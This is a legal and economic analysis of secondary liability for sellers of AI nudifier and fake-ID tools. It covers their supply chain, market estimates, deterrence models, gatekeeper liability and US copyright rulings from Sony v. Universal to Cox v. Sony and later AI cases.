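# Secondary liability and the market for AI tools built for misuse

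## The market for AI tools built for misuse, and who can be held liable

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Courts have applied it to getaway drivers, to employers, and to companies whose software people used to swap pirated music. Judges and legislators must now consider whether to apply it to sellers of AI products that customers buy mainly to abuse, defraud or deceive other people. Some websites turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude for as little as a dollar. Another sold pictures of fake passports. In each case a customer does the harm, and may be anonymous, abroad or still at school. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could also pursue the people who make and advertise the tool, and the firms that host it or collect its payments. Whether that would shrink the supply depends on how the trade works and on what they would have to prove.

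### Misuse tools and general tools

A misuse tool is a product or service whose main use is harmful or unlawful. A general tool has many lawful uses, though some people misuse it. The two are easy to tell apart when sellers openly advertise the harmful use. Nudifiers, for example, are sites, apps and bots that turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image, and their promoters often tell customers they can undress "any woman" or an ex-girlfriend.

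Other cases are harder, and researchers draw the line in different places. Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, counted a service as a nudifier only if it openly advertised making sexual images of real people without their consent, or if there was strong evidence that it did so. That excluded AI "companions" and most generators of adult content, which need no real person's picture. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) used a broader definition that included face-swap sites, video generators and photo editors if a user could upload a real person's picture and get a sexual one back.

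App stores show how much this choice matters. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project set up accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and reached 135 apps that could undress a woman in a photograph or put her in a sexual video. Together, those apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals don't measure the market for nudify apps, because they cover every use of the apps, including a great deal of harmless photo editing. Disguised apps create the opposite problem because they can be missed in a count. In *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, Gangwar (2026) reported on a network of more than 400 apps and sites, traced to a Hong Kong company, that look like harmless tools and reveal a deepfake interface only after installation.

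A general tool does not become a misuse tool just because it is heavily misused. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 requests posted on the social network X between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 that asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to change a woman's clothing or appearance. But Grok also answers ordinary questions, on subjects such as football and tax, so liability that depends on a product's main use will tend not to cover it, however many people are harmed.

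Besides nudifiers, the market includes fake-document generators, of which OnlyFake is the best documented. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), the site produced at least 10,000 images of identity documents between about 2021 and 2024, including driver's licences for all fifty US states and passports for some 56 other countries. Buyers could have the document appear as a scan or as a snapshot on a table, which banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often accept as proof of identity. According to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, the operator, Yurii Nazarenko, charged $15 apiece and claimed that neural networks made the images. Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Sellers also offer chatbots to people who write scam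 messages or malware, and face-swapping and voice-cloning tools to scammers who impersonate a relative or a boss.

### One nudifier, from the model to the payment page

A nudifier depends on a chain of suppliers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts them into eleven categories, from training data to payment processors. ClothOff, one of the nudifiers that reporters name most often, is a useful example because some of its suppliers are already in court.

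The chain starts with a base model, a large image generator trained on pictures from the web. Nobody outside ClothOff has established which one it uses. Ding and colleagues point out that nudifier sites seldom name their model. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the usual choices are Stable Diffusion and Flux, which anyone can download and alter. The model's developer is a possible defendant, but a victim who cannot find out which model made the picture does not know which developer to sue.

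Many nudifiers probably use a fine-tuned variant, a version of the model altered by further training. Often this is a LoRA, a small add-on file trained on a handful of photographs so that the model reproduces one person's face or body. Public marketplaces host tens of thousands of these files, and some makers earn money from them. *Monet* (2026), a study of open image models tuned for harmful services, collected 1,393 outside links from the models' descriptions and other listing data, and 43 per cent led to platforms that sell paid access. A victim could sue the person who uploaded the variant or the marketplace that carries it.

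The operator of a hosted service, a website that takes a photograph and returns the fake, is the obvious defendant. A New Jersey teenager whose classmates used ClothOff on her picture has sued a British Virgin Islands company, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., and the app's developers, according to New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station. Operators can be hard to identify. In Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024), investigative reporters had to trace a tangle of domains before they could connect ClothOff to three other nudifiers, DrawNudes, Nudify and Undress. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the same problem across the trade. One of the busiest sites had a company registration in England, with a residential address in Norwich, and another in Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law. One firm took customers'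 money and another provided the service.

Customers can also reach ClothOff through bots on the messaging service Telegram. India Weekly reported that the New Jersey plaintiff therefore named Telegram as a nominal defendant. This generally means a party that a plaintiff joins so that a court's order will bind it, without accusing it of the alleged wrong. Apple and Google are in a similar position for nudifiers that come as phone apps.

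Advertising adds possible defendants, because nudifier sellers buy ads on large platforms and pay affiliates, outside promoters who earn a share of each sale they bring in. Meta ran at least 11,000 nudifier ads in roughly the first eight months of 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*). One seller claims to have paid affiliates $2.6 million, but Patane could not verify this.

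Sellers work hardest to hide how they are paid. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced payments on 28 sites and found that a "pay by card" button often led to a cryptocurrency intermediary. Some sites took Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that users buy through Apple or Google. One site with over a million visits a month used a public form to recruit "dealers", offering $1,000 to $5,000 a month to people who would accept customers' payments on their own Venmo or Cash App accounts. These dealers could also be defendants, and may well live within the court's jurisdiction.

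The last firms in the chain keep the site online and let users sign in. One is Cloudflare, which serves more than half of the sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample. These firms are the easiest to find and the furthest from the harm. The researchers saw no sign that the hosting or payment companies knew what they were serving. Companies further along the chain are easier to reach but less to blame, and much of the law on secondary liability concerns how far along it a plaintiff may go.

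### How large the trade is

Outside counts of nudifiers go back to 2023, when Graphika found 34 providers with over 24 million unique visitors in one month. In July 2025, researcher Santiago Lakatos and the publication Indicator examined 85 sites and estimated that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and made up to $36 million a year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue has published the latest and largest count, which covers 181 sites with a combined average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The busiest site drew more than 9 million.

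These figures are not a reliable guide to growth, because each team chose its own sites and the longest list also has the widest definition. Indicator found that ten of the top sites it follows received just over 10 million visits in October 2025. The ten busiest sites on the Institute's list received 161 million visits in the three months from December, or about 54 million a month. Some of the gap may be real growth, but a fivefold jump in so short a time is hard to believe, and the choice of sites probably explains most of it. Comparisons that hold the sites fixed are more useful. Indicator's ten sites gained 4 per cent in six months, while ClothOff's main domain more than doubled its earlier monthly average, to 1.98 million visits. Patane's study, which runs to March 2026, tracked promotion and did not estimate customer numbers, but it found sellers still adapting to each new round of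 moderation.

The revenue estimate warrants more caution than the traffic figures. Lakatos based it on a manual review of the sites and data from third-party platforms, without seeing the operators' accounts. It also leaves out sales through Telegram, as Thred noted. At 18.5 million visitors a month, $36 million a year comes to about 16 cents per visitor per month. Subscriptions commonly cost $10 to $20 a month, so the estimate would hold if roughly one visitor in 60 to 120 paid for one, which is believable for a service that gives away its first few images and charges for the rest. The affiliate claim also supports the estimate. A seller that really paid out $2.6 million, at a share of up to 40 per cent, took in at least $6.5 million through referrals alone. Although small for an industry, these sums are large for a handful of operators with few costs.

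### Direct and secondary, civil and criminal

The student who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude is the direct wrongdoer. If a court holds the site's owner responsible for what the student did, the owner's liability is secondary. A hosted service makes this distinction less clear, because the student supplies the picture but the seller's computers make the fake. The New Jersey plaintiff alleges that ClothOff itself transformed her photograph, Indicator reported. A legislature can also remove the distinction by forbidding the supply of the tool, as Minnesota did in May 2026 with a ban on services that let users nudify an image. The seller is then the direct wrongdoer, and nobody has to prove that a user broke any law. OnlyFake's operator was in much the same position, because the charge concerned the documents and not what a buyer later did with one at a bank.

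Liability can also be civil or criminal. In a civil case a victim, or sometimes a government, asks a court for money or for an injunction, an order to stop. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, the penalties include prison, and the standard of proof is higher. Secondary criminal liability usually also requires a guilty purpose, and lawyers call the required state of mind scienter. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, contrasts two American prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-ads site, rewrote prostitution ads to get them past moderation; two executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted others. FedEx kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it treated them like any other customer, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A seller who advertises a way to undress ex-girlfriends in photos gives prosecutors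 strong evidence of scienter, whereas merely developing a general image model does not.

Lawmakers first targeted users. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly target technology companies; most of the rest punish the people who make, request or share the images. Those people are numerous and often anonymous, and in the school cases they are children, whom few prosecutors want to jail and who have no money to pay damages. A case against one user also does nothing to stop the next, whereas a successful case against a supplier might protect everyone its customers would have targeted. That is presumably why San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 nudifier sites at once. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that a federal judge declined to block Minnesota's ban in September 2026, accepting that the state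 could act against the supply of the tool instead of waiting to pursue users once the images exist. But many suppliers are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay or no court can reach them, so the threat of a judgment does little to deter them.

### Fewer tools, fewer users or less harm

Success could mean three different things, and a law might achieve one without the others. The number of tools is the simplest measure to count but also the easiest to get wrong, because one operator may run many sites. Among the 28 sites it studied closely, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least a dozen groups of domains with signs of a common owner, apparently kept partly as backups in case of takedowns. Closing one domain may therefore leave the seller in business. A count can also include sellers that no longer operate. Frank on Fraud noted that OnlyFake's website was still up after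 its operator pleaded guilty, so a count of live pages would have included it even though it probably could no longer deliver.

Counting users is a better measure, provided it includes those who move to another supplier. Displacement is the share of a closed seller's customers who make that move, and it can make an apparent success disappear when more suppliers are counted. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudifiers in both big app stores. By June the same search terms turned up none. Yet in October the Tech Transparency Project found 135 such apps. Both stores blocked words such as "nudify" and "undress", but searches for terms like "face swap" and "AI video generator" still worked.

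The main aim of closing these tools is to reduce harm, which is also the hardest effect to measure. In a survey by the child-safety group Thorn, cited by the Online Journalism Awards, 6 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. UNICEF puts the number of child victims at up to 1.2 million across 11 countries. Victims rarely know which tool made the picture, so such surveys cannot easily separate the effect of closing a nudifier from a change in what people do with Grok. Harm and traffic may also change by different amounts. If a closure deters bored schoolboys who would not look for a replacement, the number of victims in schools may drop sharply while total visits barely change. A closure that deters only the curious would cut traffic without reducing the number of victims.

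All three measures need a comparison. Flat traffic at the leading sites in 2025 could mean that a year of lawsuits and takedowns achieved nothing, or that it prevented growth. To tell which is true, researchers would need data from a similar place without the law, or a long enough record from before it. They could compare Minnesota with its neighbours if someone counted visits by state.

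## How liability changes a seller's decision to stay in the market

Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that a person weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected sanction, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation* (Lemley and Reese, 2004) applies this approach, which comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on crime, to music piracy. If the only penalty for burglary were giving back the loot, burglary would be profitable whenever there was any chance of getting away with it. If the police catch one burglar in ten, the fine has to be about ten times the haul to remove the expected profit.

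### When a seller stays

The seller of a misuse tool faces a similar calculation every year, except that a court cannot collect more than the seller has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident. That person will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000, because either one takes everything. Combining Becker's point with Shavell's gives a simple rule. A seller stays in the market while

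R − C > p × min(S, A)

Here R is the year's revenue, C the year's costs, p the chance of a sanction in that year, S the size of the sanction and A the assets a court can reach. The term min(S, A) is the smaller of S and A. The rule simplifies by assuming that sellers care only about money and neither avoid nor seek risk.

To drive a seller out, the sum a court can collect has to reach (R − C) / p. If p falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the required sum doubles. Lemley and Reese cite an argument by Kaplow and Shavell that very large penalties on a few offenders are the cheapest way to enforce a law. That works only while the offender can pay. Once S is larger than A, raising the fine has no effect on the seller's decision, and the state has to find more sellers, reach more of their assets or threaten something other than a fine.

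Small sellers are hard to deter on these terms. Suppose a seller owns nothing except the profits of the business and has saved all of them for two years. A court could take two years' profit, so p would have to reach one-half before the expected loss matched the gain from one more year. After five years of saving, p would have to reach only one-fifth. A seller who spends the profits as they come in is even harder to deter, because a court could take less.

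The risk of a closure order gives a seller no reason to leave now, because leaving voluntarily means giving up the same future profits. The rule therefore omits it. That risk might deter a newcomer who still has to recover setup costs, but a nudifier costs little to set up. Closure orders can still reduce supply directly by shutting down capacity.

### A worked example

Lakatos and Indicator estimated that the 85 sites they examined make up to $36 million a year in revenue. As an illustration, an even split of $36 million would give each site about $424,000. If costs take half, each site makes a yearly profit of about $212,000.

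Suppose each site has a 10 per cent chance every year of a $100,000 penalty, the amount Briver agreed to pay after San Francisco sued it. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, so the seller stays. A single penalty of $500,000, the maximum in Minnesota's ban, would raise the expected cost to $50,000, still less than a quarter of the profit. The seller would leave only if the penalty came to about $2.1 million and a court could collect it. A smaller penalty works like a tax. An expected cost of $10,000 is about 2.4 per cent of revenue, so a seller who passed it all on to customers would add 24 cents to a $10 subscription.

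The 10 per cent is a defensible guess. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers a campaign that was then about eighteen months old. Suing 22 sites in that time works out to roughly 17 per cent a year of the 85 that Lakatos examined, or 8 per cent a year of the 181 that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found. These are the odds of being sued, and the odds of paying anything are lower.

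Costs may be well under half of revenue. Affiliates take up to 40 per cent of the sales they bring in, but referrals from other websites made up only about 16 per cent of visits to the ten busiest sites on the Institute's list. If costs were a quarter of revenue, the sum needed to drive a seller out would rise to about $3.2 million. But $36 million is the top of the revenue estimate. If true revenue were a quarter of that, and costs were half of revenue, about $530,000 would be enough.

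The assumption that all sites earn the same amount is the least realistic. If 18 of the 85 sites earned nearly all the money, each would take in about $2 million a year and clear about $1 million, and the collectable penalty would have to reach about $10 million to push them out. The other 67 would earn next to nothing and might leave at the first warning letter. A law could therefore remove most of the sites while barely reducing total sales.

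### Sellers whom no court can reach

A seller can escape liability by staying hidden or by having no assets to take. Economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them. A disappearing defendant is unlikely to be found (a low p), while a judgment-proof defendant has few assets (a low A). The distinction matters because better detective work helps only against sellers who are hiding.

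Many nudifier sellers are hard both to identify and to collect from. On 80 per cent of the domains in the Institute's sample, a privacy service hid the owner's name in the public register. The researchers identified 14 companies, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was simply registered in one country with public ownership records. Suppose such a company runs the average site from the example and keeps $20,000 where an American court can seize it. If the chance of a judgment is 10 per cent a year, the expected cost of liability is $2,000 a year, whether the judgment is for $100,000 or $100 million.

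Shavell's possible remedies were to make people in a risky business buy liability insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, extend liability to others who have some relationship with the wrongdoer, regulate the activity directly, or threaten prison. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warned that the insurance and asset requirements can shut out people with few assets whose business ought to go ahead. A more basic problem with misuse tools is that an anonymous website would not buy the insurance. Compulsory insurance suits car owners and chemical plants because the authorities know who they are.

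Prison is a more promising deterrent because it doesn't depend on the seller's assets, A. A seller who values avoiding a prison sentence at $2.1 million, and who faces a 10 per cent chance of one each year, should stop running an average nudifier business even if they have no money. Quite a few people might value several years of freedom that highly. But p here is the chance of arrest and conviction, which is close to zero for an operator in a country that won't extradite.

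### Where the customers go

When a seller leaves or a court closes its site, supply falls by the capacity closed multiplied by (1 − d), where d is the share of trade that moves to other sellers. The busiest site in the Institute's count drew about 22 per cent of all visitors. If it closed and 80 per cent of its trade moved elsewhere, total supply would fall by about 4.4 per cent. Enforcers would have to close about 50 average-sized sites among the other 180 to achieve the same small reduction, so large sellers are much more worth closing, even though they are harder to deter than small ones.

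The same seller may recover the lost trade. According to the Institute, most of these sites run on standard web software that lets an operator restore the service quickly after a takedown. If losing a domain name costs two weeks' sales, the average site in the example loses about $16,000 in revenue. More than half of the visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went straight to the address, and the site may lose them for a while when the address changes. But most of the 28 sites the Institute studied closely also had Telegram channels, bots or affiliate groups, through which an operator could send out a new address. An order that binds the operator personally is therefore far more useful than one that blocks a domain, if anyone can find the operator.

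Casual users are less likely to move to another site when one closes. Suppose that of every hundred visitors, 99 take the one to five free images that most nudifiers offer and one spends $10, which buys between 20 and 100 images at the usual prices. The free users make between about 100 and 500 images, so they probably account for most of the abuse while bringing in no money. If half of the free users give up after a closure and the paying customer finds another site, d is about 0.5 counted in people and 1 in revenue. The trade then earns as much as before with perhaps half as many victims, a drop that revenue figures alone would not show.

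When some sellers leave, the rest can charge more or give away fewer free images, which deters people who are only curious. Higher prices also raise the remaining sellers' profit (R − C), so driving them out takes a larger penalty and newcomers have more reason to enter. Partial enforcement may therefore leave a smaller, more expensive market instead of closing it.

Some suppliers earn no money, so R has to include other rewards. Otherwise the rule implies that anyone with costs and no revenue will quit at once. The Institute found people on the message board 4chan who make fake nudes on request, and some said they did it for the approval of other users, who call them "wizards". Such people might be easy to deter if they could be identified, since a hobby is worth less than a $212,000 business and some hobbyists have savings and a job to lose. But they post anonymously, so p is tiny. The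 software they share also stays available after they stop. Lemley and Reese noted that DeCSS, a program for getting around the copy protection on DVDs, remained easy to find after an American court banned one website from distributing it.

### Liability for gatekeepers

If a court can't reach the seller, it may be able to reach a firm the seller depends on. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the familiar cases. According to Shavell, extending liability reduces risk to the degree that the third party has assets of its own at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. A large payment company has the assets, but its control depends on how easily the seller can find another way to be paid.

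Landes and Lichtman (2003), in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, ask the same question about photocopier makers, computer manufacturers and internet providers whose products people use to copy illegally. Suing such companies appealed to copyright owners because it was cheaper than suing users. Lemley and Reese estimated that taking even a small copyright case through trial could cost $250,000, and the music service Napster had seventy million users at its peak. One suit against Napster could replace millions of suits against its users.

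A gatekeeper also decides whether to keep each customer, and it has much less to gain from a nudifier than the seller does. Suppose a web host makes $1,000 a year from a nudifier's account. A 1 per cent chance of a $200,000 penalty has an expected cost of $2,000, so the host closes the account. Unlike a seller who can't be found, the host would actually have to pay the penalty. The nudifier then has to buy worse or more expensive hosting, which raises C. If a payment processor makes the same decision, the nudifier loses card payments, which lowers R. This puts pressure on the seller even if no one can identify the seller or find its money.

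Cloudflare and Vercel deliver roughly three-quarters of the sites in the Institute's sample, so if either stopped serving them, many sellers would be disrupted at once. But the Institute expects operators to move quickly to other providers, and concludes that lasting enforcement would probably require the providers to act together.

The host's small stake also makes it a poor judge of which customers to drop. Lemley and Reese, drawing on work by Assaf Hamdani and others, argue that online intermediaries take material down too readily because they earn so little from any one posting. A host that drops a nudifier over a 1 per cent risk will drop a lawful art site or sex-education project over the same risk, and it has no financial reason to find out which it is hosting.

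### Why lawful toolmakers may leave first

Over-deterrence occurs when liability drives out activity that does more good than harm. Under the inequality, this could happen while the worst sellers stay in the market. Suppose a photo-editing company has $50 million in assets and a face-swap feature that earns $300,000 a year in profit. Some customers use the feature to make sexual images of real people, and the company's lawyers see a 5 per cent chance each year of a $10 million judgment. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, more than the feature earns, so the company removes it. The nudifier in the worked example stays open, despite having twice the chance of a sanction, because it has far less to lose. People who wanted to put their own face on a film poster lose the feature, and some of those who wanted nudes go to the nudifier.

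Lemley and Reese divided the social cost of suing toolmakers into three parts: the lawful uses that stop, the efficiency lost when people must use a worse technology, and the inventions that nobody makes for fear of a lawsuit. They thought Napster was fairly easy to condemn because the evidence suggested that the record companies that sued owned at least 87 per cent of the files its users traded. They thought later file-sharing programs were harder cases because people used them for a wider mix of material. By that reasoning, a site that advertises undressing "any woman" is easier to condemn than Napster was, while a general face-swap or voice-cloning tool is harder.

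Scholars disagreed about how much weight to give the lost inventions. According to Lemley and Reese, Landes and Lichtman wanted courts to weigh a technology's benefits against its harms, and argued that the threat of liability gives makers a reason to design out the harm. Lemley and Reese replied that courts would undervalue anything new. Film studios, for example, tried to stop the video recorder, which later opened a large new market for them. This reply is persuasive for voice cloning, whose lawful uses are still developing, but weak for nudifiers, because it is hard to imagine what benefit a court would overlook.

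The choice of liability rule can reduce the damage. Under strict liability a seller pays for any harm the product causes, and under negligence only if the seller failed to take reasonable care. Shavell proved that negligence gives people with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose a small developer with $30,000 makes a lawful photo app that could cause $100,000 of harm. A filter costing $2,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of that harm from 10 to 5 per cent, preventing an expected $5,000 of harm, so it is worth installing. Under strict liability, the filter saves the developer only $1,500 a year, because the developer can lose at most $30,000, so the developer doesn't install it. Under negligence, installing it removes the liability and saves $3,000 a year, so the developer does.

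There is no careful way to sell a nudifier, so its seller can't avoid liability under a negligence rule by taking precautions. The rule spares lawful makers who do take precautions, but it leads to long arguments over which precautions are reasonable. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence for developers of general AI models on the related ground that it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer. But the paper also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that studies how people misuse its model may produce evidence that a future plaintiff could use against it.

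### What to look for in past cases

Lawyers have used secondary liability and bans on tools against file-sharing software, drug paraphernalia and guns, and the inequality suggests what to check in each case. The order in which sellers left matters most. If the inequality holds, companies with a name, an office and money left first, and anonymous or penniless sellers left last. A market can therefore look much cleaner after a big lawsuit even though the remaining sellers are the ones the law can't reach. It also matters whether any sellers left without being sued. If only the defendants closed, the law shut sellers down one at a time and deterred nobody else.

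The size of a judgment is a poor guide to its effect on other sellers unless it was paid. A huge award against a bankrupt company should worry them less than a modest one collected in full, though publicity about the huge award may still frighten some of them. Researchers need to track total use for a year or more, because if users are switching to other tools, use would drop sharply and then recover. Even a lasting fall may have another cause, such as a cheap lawful alternative that arrived at about the same time.

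Sellers may also have responded by changing form, from a company with a central service to free software with no owner, or from open advertising to a disguise. A disguise lowers p, but it also loses the seller customers who can no longer find the product, so the change may still reduce harm. The lawful products that liability drove out are the hardest to count. A firm that withdrew one may have said why, but a product that nobody dared to launch leaves no record, so histories of these cases probably understate over-deterrence.

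## Contributory and inducement liability after Cox v. Sony

A seller's chance of facing a sanction depends partly on what a plaintiff has to prove. American courts have addressed this in some detail in copyright law, because film studios and record companies have spent decades trying to hold toolmakers liable for their customers' copying. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so judges have developed the rules case by case. The Supreme Court set out the latest and strictest version on 25 March 2026 in Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment.

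### From the video recorder to file-sharing

The basic idea is more than a century old. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) starts with a 1911 case about a film of *Ben Hur*. The Kalem Company had made the film without permission from the novel's publisher and sold copies to dealers. Kalem argued that it had only sold film, and that any infringement happened when theatres showed it. The Supreme Court held the company liable because it had advertised the film for that use. The justices distinguished Kalem from a seller who merely suspects or knows that a buyer will do something illegal.

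Sony v. Universal (1984) concerned a seller that had not promoted anything illegal. Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because customers taped broadcast programmes without permission. By five votes to four, the justices borrowed a rule from patent law. Someone who knowingly sells a part made specially for an infringing machine is liable, but someone who sells a staple article, meaning an ordinary product with a substantial lawful use, is not. The rule is about intent. A court can fairly presume that someone selling a product good only for infringement wants people to infringe, but it can't presume this from the sale alone if people can also use the product lawfully.

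Viewers mostly used the Betamax to record a programme and watch it later. The big sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers testified that they did not mind, and the majority held that such recording was fair use, an exception to copyright, even when the owner objected. Justice Stevens wrote that a product "need merely be capable" of substantial lawful uses. The Court did not say how much lawful use counts as substantial, and it declined to do so when film studios asked again in 2005.

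MGM v. Grokster concerned two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away programs for copying files directly from other people's computers. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted. An appeals court still ruled for the companies because people could also use the software to share free material such as Shakespeare. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that Sony v. Universal limits what a court may presume about a seller's intent from the sale of a product, but a court can still consider direct evidence of that intent. Under the inducement rule, a company that distributes a product to promote infringement, and shows that aim in its words or actions, is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product has lawful uses.

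Justice Souter, whose opinion FindLaw reproduces, relied on four kinds of evidence and did not treat them equally.

| Evidence | What the companies did | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to users | Sent out banner ads and newsletters, and helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films | The best proof of intent, though not the only kind |
| Courting Napster's users | StreamCast planned to capture Napster's users if a court shut Napster down; Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it | Strong: it indicated a "principal, if not exclusive" intent to bring about infringement |
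| No filtering | Neither company tried to block copyrighted files, and StreamCast turned down an offer of help | Supporting evidence, not enough alone |
| Revenue that grew with use | Both sold advertising, so more downloading meant more money | Supporting evidence, not enough alone |

Documents that customers never saw also counted as evidence. StreamCast drafted one advertisement to ask Napster's users what they would do to "get around" a fee or a shutdown. Souter wrote that it did not matter whether the company ever ran it, because the draft was evidence of the company's purpose. The plaintiff must also show that users actually infringed, which nobody seriously disputed here. The justices held that the evidence was strong enough for the case to go forward and sent it back without entering a final judgment against the companies.

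In his blog post *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*, Eric Goldman doubted that the Napster evidence would matter often, because few companies attract a large number of infringing users and then collapse, leaving rivals to compete for those users. The market for misuse tools may be an exception. If a court shut down a nudifier and a rival then bought search ads on its name, the rival would be doing what StreamCast planned to do.

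### What Cox changed

Lower courts meanwhile applied a broader rule from a 1971 federal appeals court decision, under which a company was liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. The rule mattered most for services, because a service provider stays in touch with its customers and can learn which of them are infringing. In 2013 and 2014 record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who appeared to be sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with warnings. Over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

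A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, or slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory liability, because Cox had kept serving customers it expected to infringe again so it could keep collecting their fees.

All nine justices voted to reverse that finding, seven of them in an opinion by Justice Thomas. Thomas wrote, in a passage quoted by Ochoa, that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing either that the provider induced infringement, actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that the service is tailored to infringement, with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, points out that these two routes match the two forms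 of secondary liability in the patent statute. Cox had done neither, since it had warned and suspended infringing customers, however half-heartedly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

Knowing about infringement and continuing to provide the service is no longer enough for contributory liability. Thomas relied on Kalem and Grokster for the point that neither knowing about infringement nor failing to prevent it proves intent. He also reasoned that Congress usually says so when it wants one party to be liable for another's wrong, and that the Court should not extend copyright liability beyond the forms it had already recognised. A plaintiff can now lose even after proving that a provider knew which account was infringing and kept it open for the money.

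Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony never learned which of its customers used a Betamax to infringe. An internet provider can learn which accounts infringe, and so can a company that runs an AI model on its own servers. Ochoa adds that the Grokster concurrence Thomas relied on for the second route did not describe the two routes as the only ones.

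Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but on a narrower ground. They would have kept a third basis for liability, common-law aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who acts knowing that harm is substantially certain may count as intending it. They thought Cox did not know enough because an infringement notice identified only an internet connection, which several people in a house or thousands in a university or hospital may share.

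The disagreement could matter a lot for hosted AI. A company whose image service records every request by account has much of the knowledge that Cox lacked. If a customer repeatedly asks for infringing images and the company keeps supplying them, a court might infer intent under Sotomayor's approach. Under the majority's approach it would not, unless the company had also encouraged the customer or built a service with no substantial use besides infringement.

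Plaintiffs still have other copyright claims. Vicarious liability does not require knowledge of the infringement and covers a company that can control the infringement and profits directly from it. A company may also be directly liable if it makes the copy itself, as a hosted AI service arguably does.

### AI companies since the ruling

Cox quickly undermined claims based on what users did with chatbots. *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the ruling cast doubt on a new theory that a California judge had just let authors add to their case against Meta. The *New York Times* and the *Daily News* had accused OpenAI of materially contributing to infringement by its users, but agreed to drop the claim after Cox. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory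 infringement claim* (2026), the judge dismissed it with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again. Judge Stein also refused to let them add new contributory theories against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause. The publisher Ziff Davis gave up its active claim on the same terms but may still return to its claims over newer models, from o1 to GPT-5. Another group of plaintiffs, Advance Local Media, had withdrawn its claims in July, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026) predicted that most of the others would fail too.

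Claims based on something the company had built or advertised have done better. Authors sued the chipmaker NVIDIA over scripts it supplied with a toolkit for training language models. The scripts downloaded and prepared The Pile, a text collection that allegedly included about 196,640 pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) argued in a brief that its toolkit was a general-purpose platform with substantial legitimate uses, and that the plaintiffs had pointed to no advertising. In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory claim proceed on both routes. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that Tigar examined the scripts separately from the toolkit and accepted for the moment that their only purpose was to speed up infringement. On inducement, he held that advertising is only one example of encouragement, and that writing and distributing the download code could be another.

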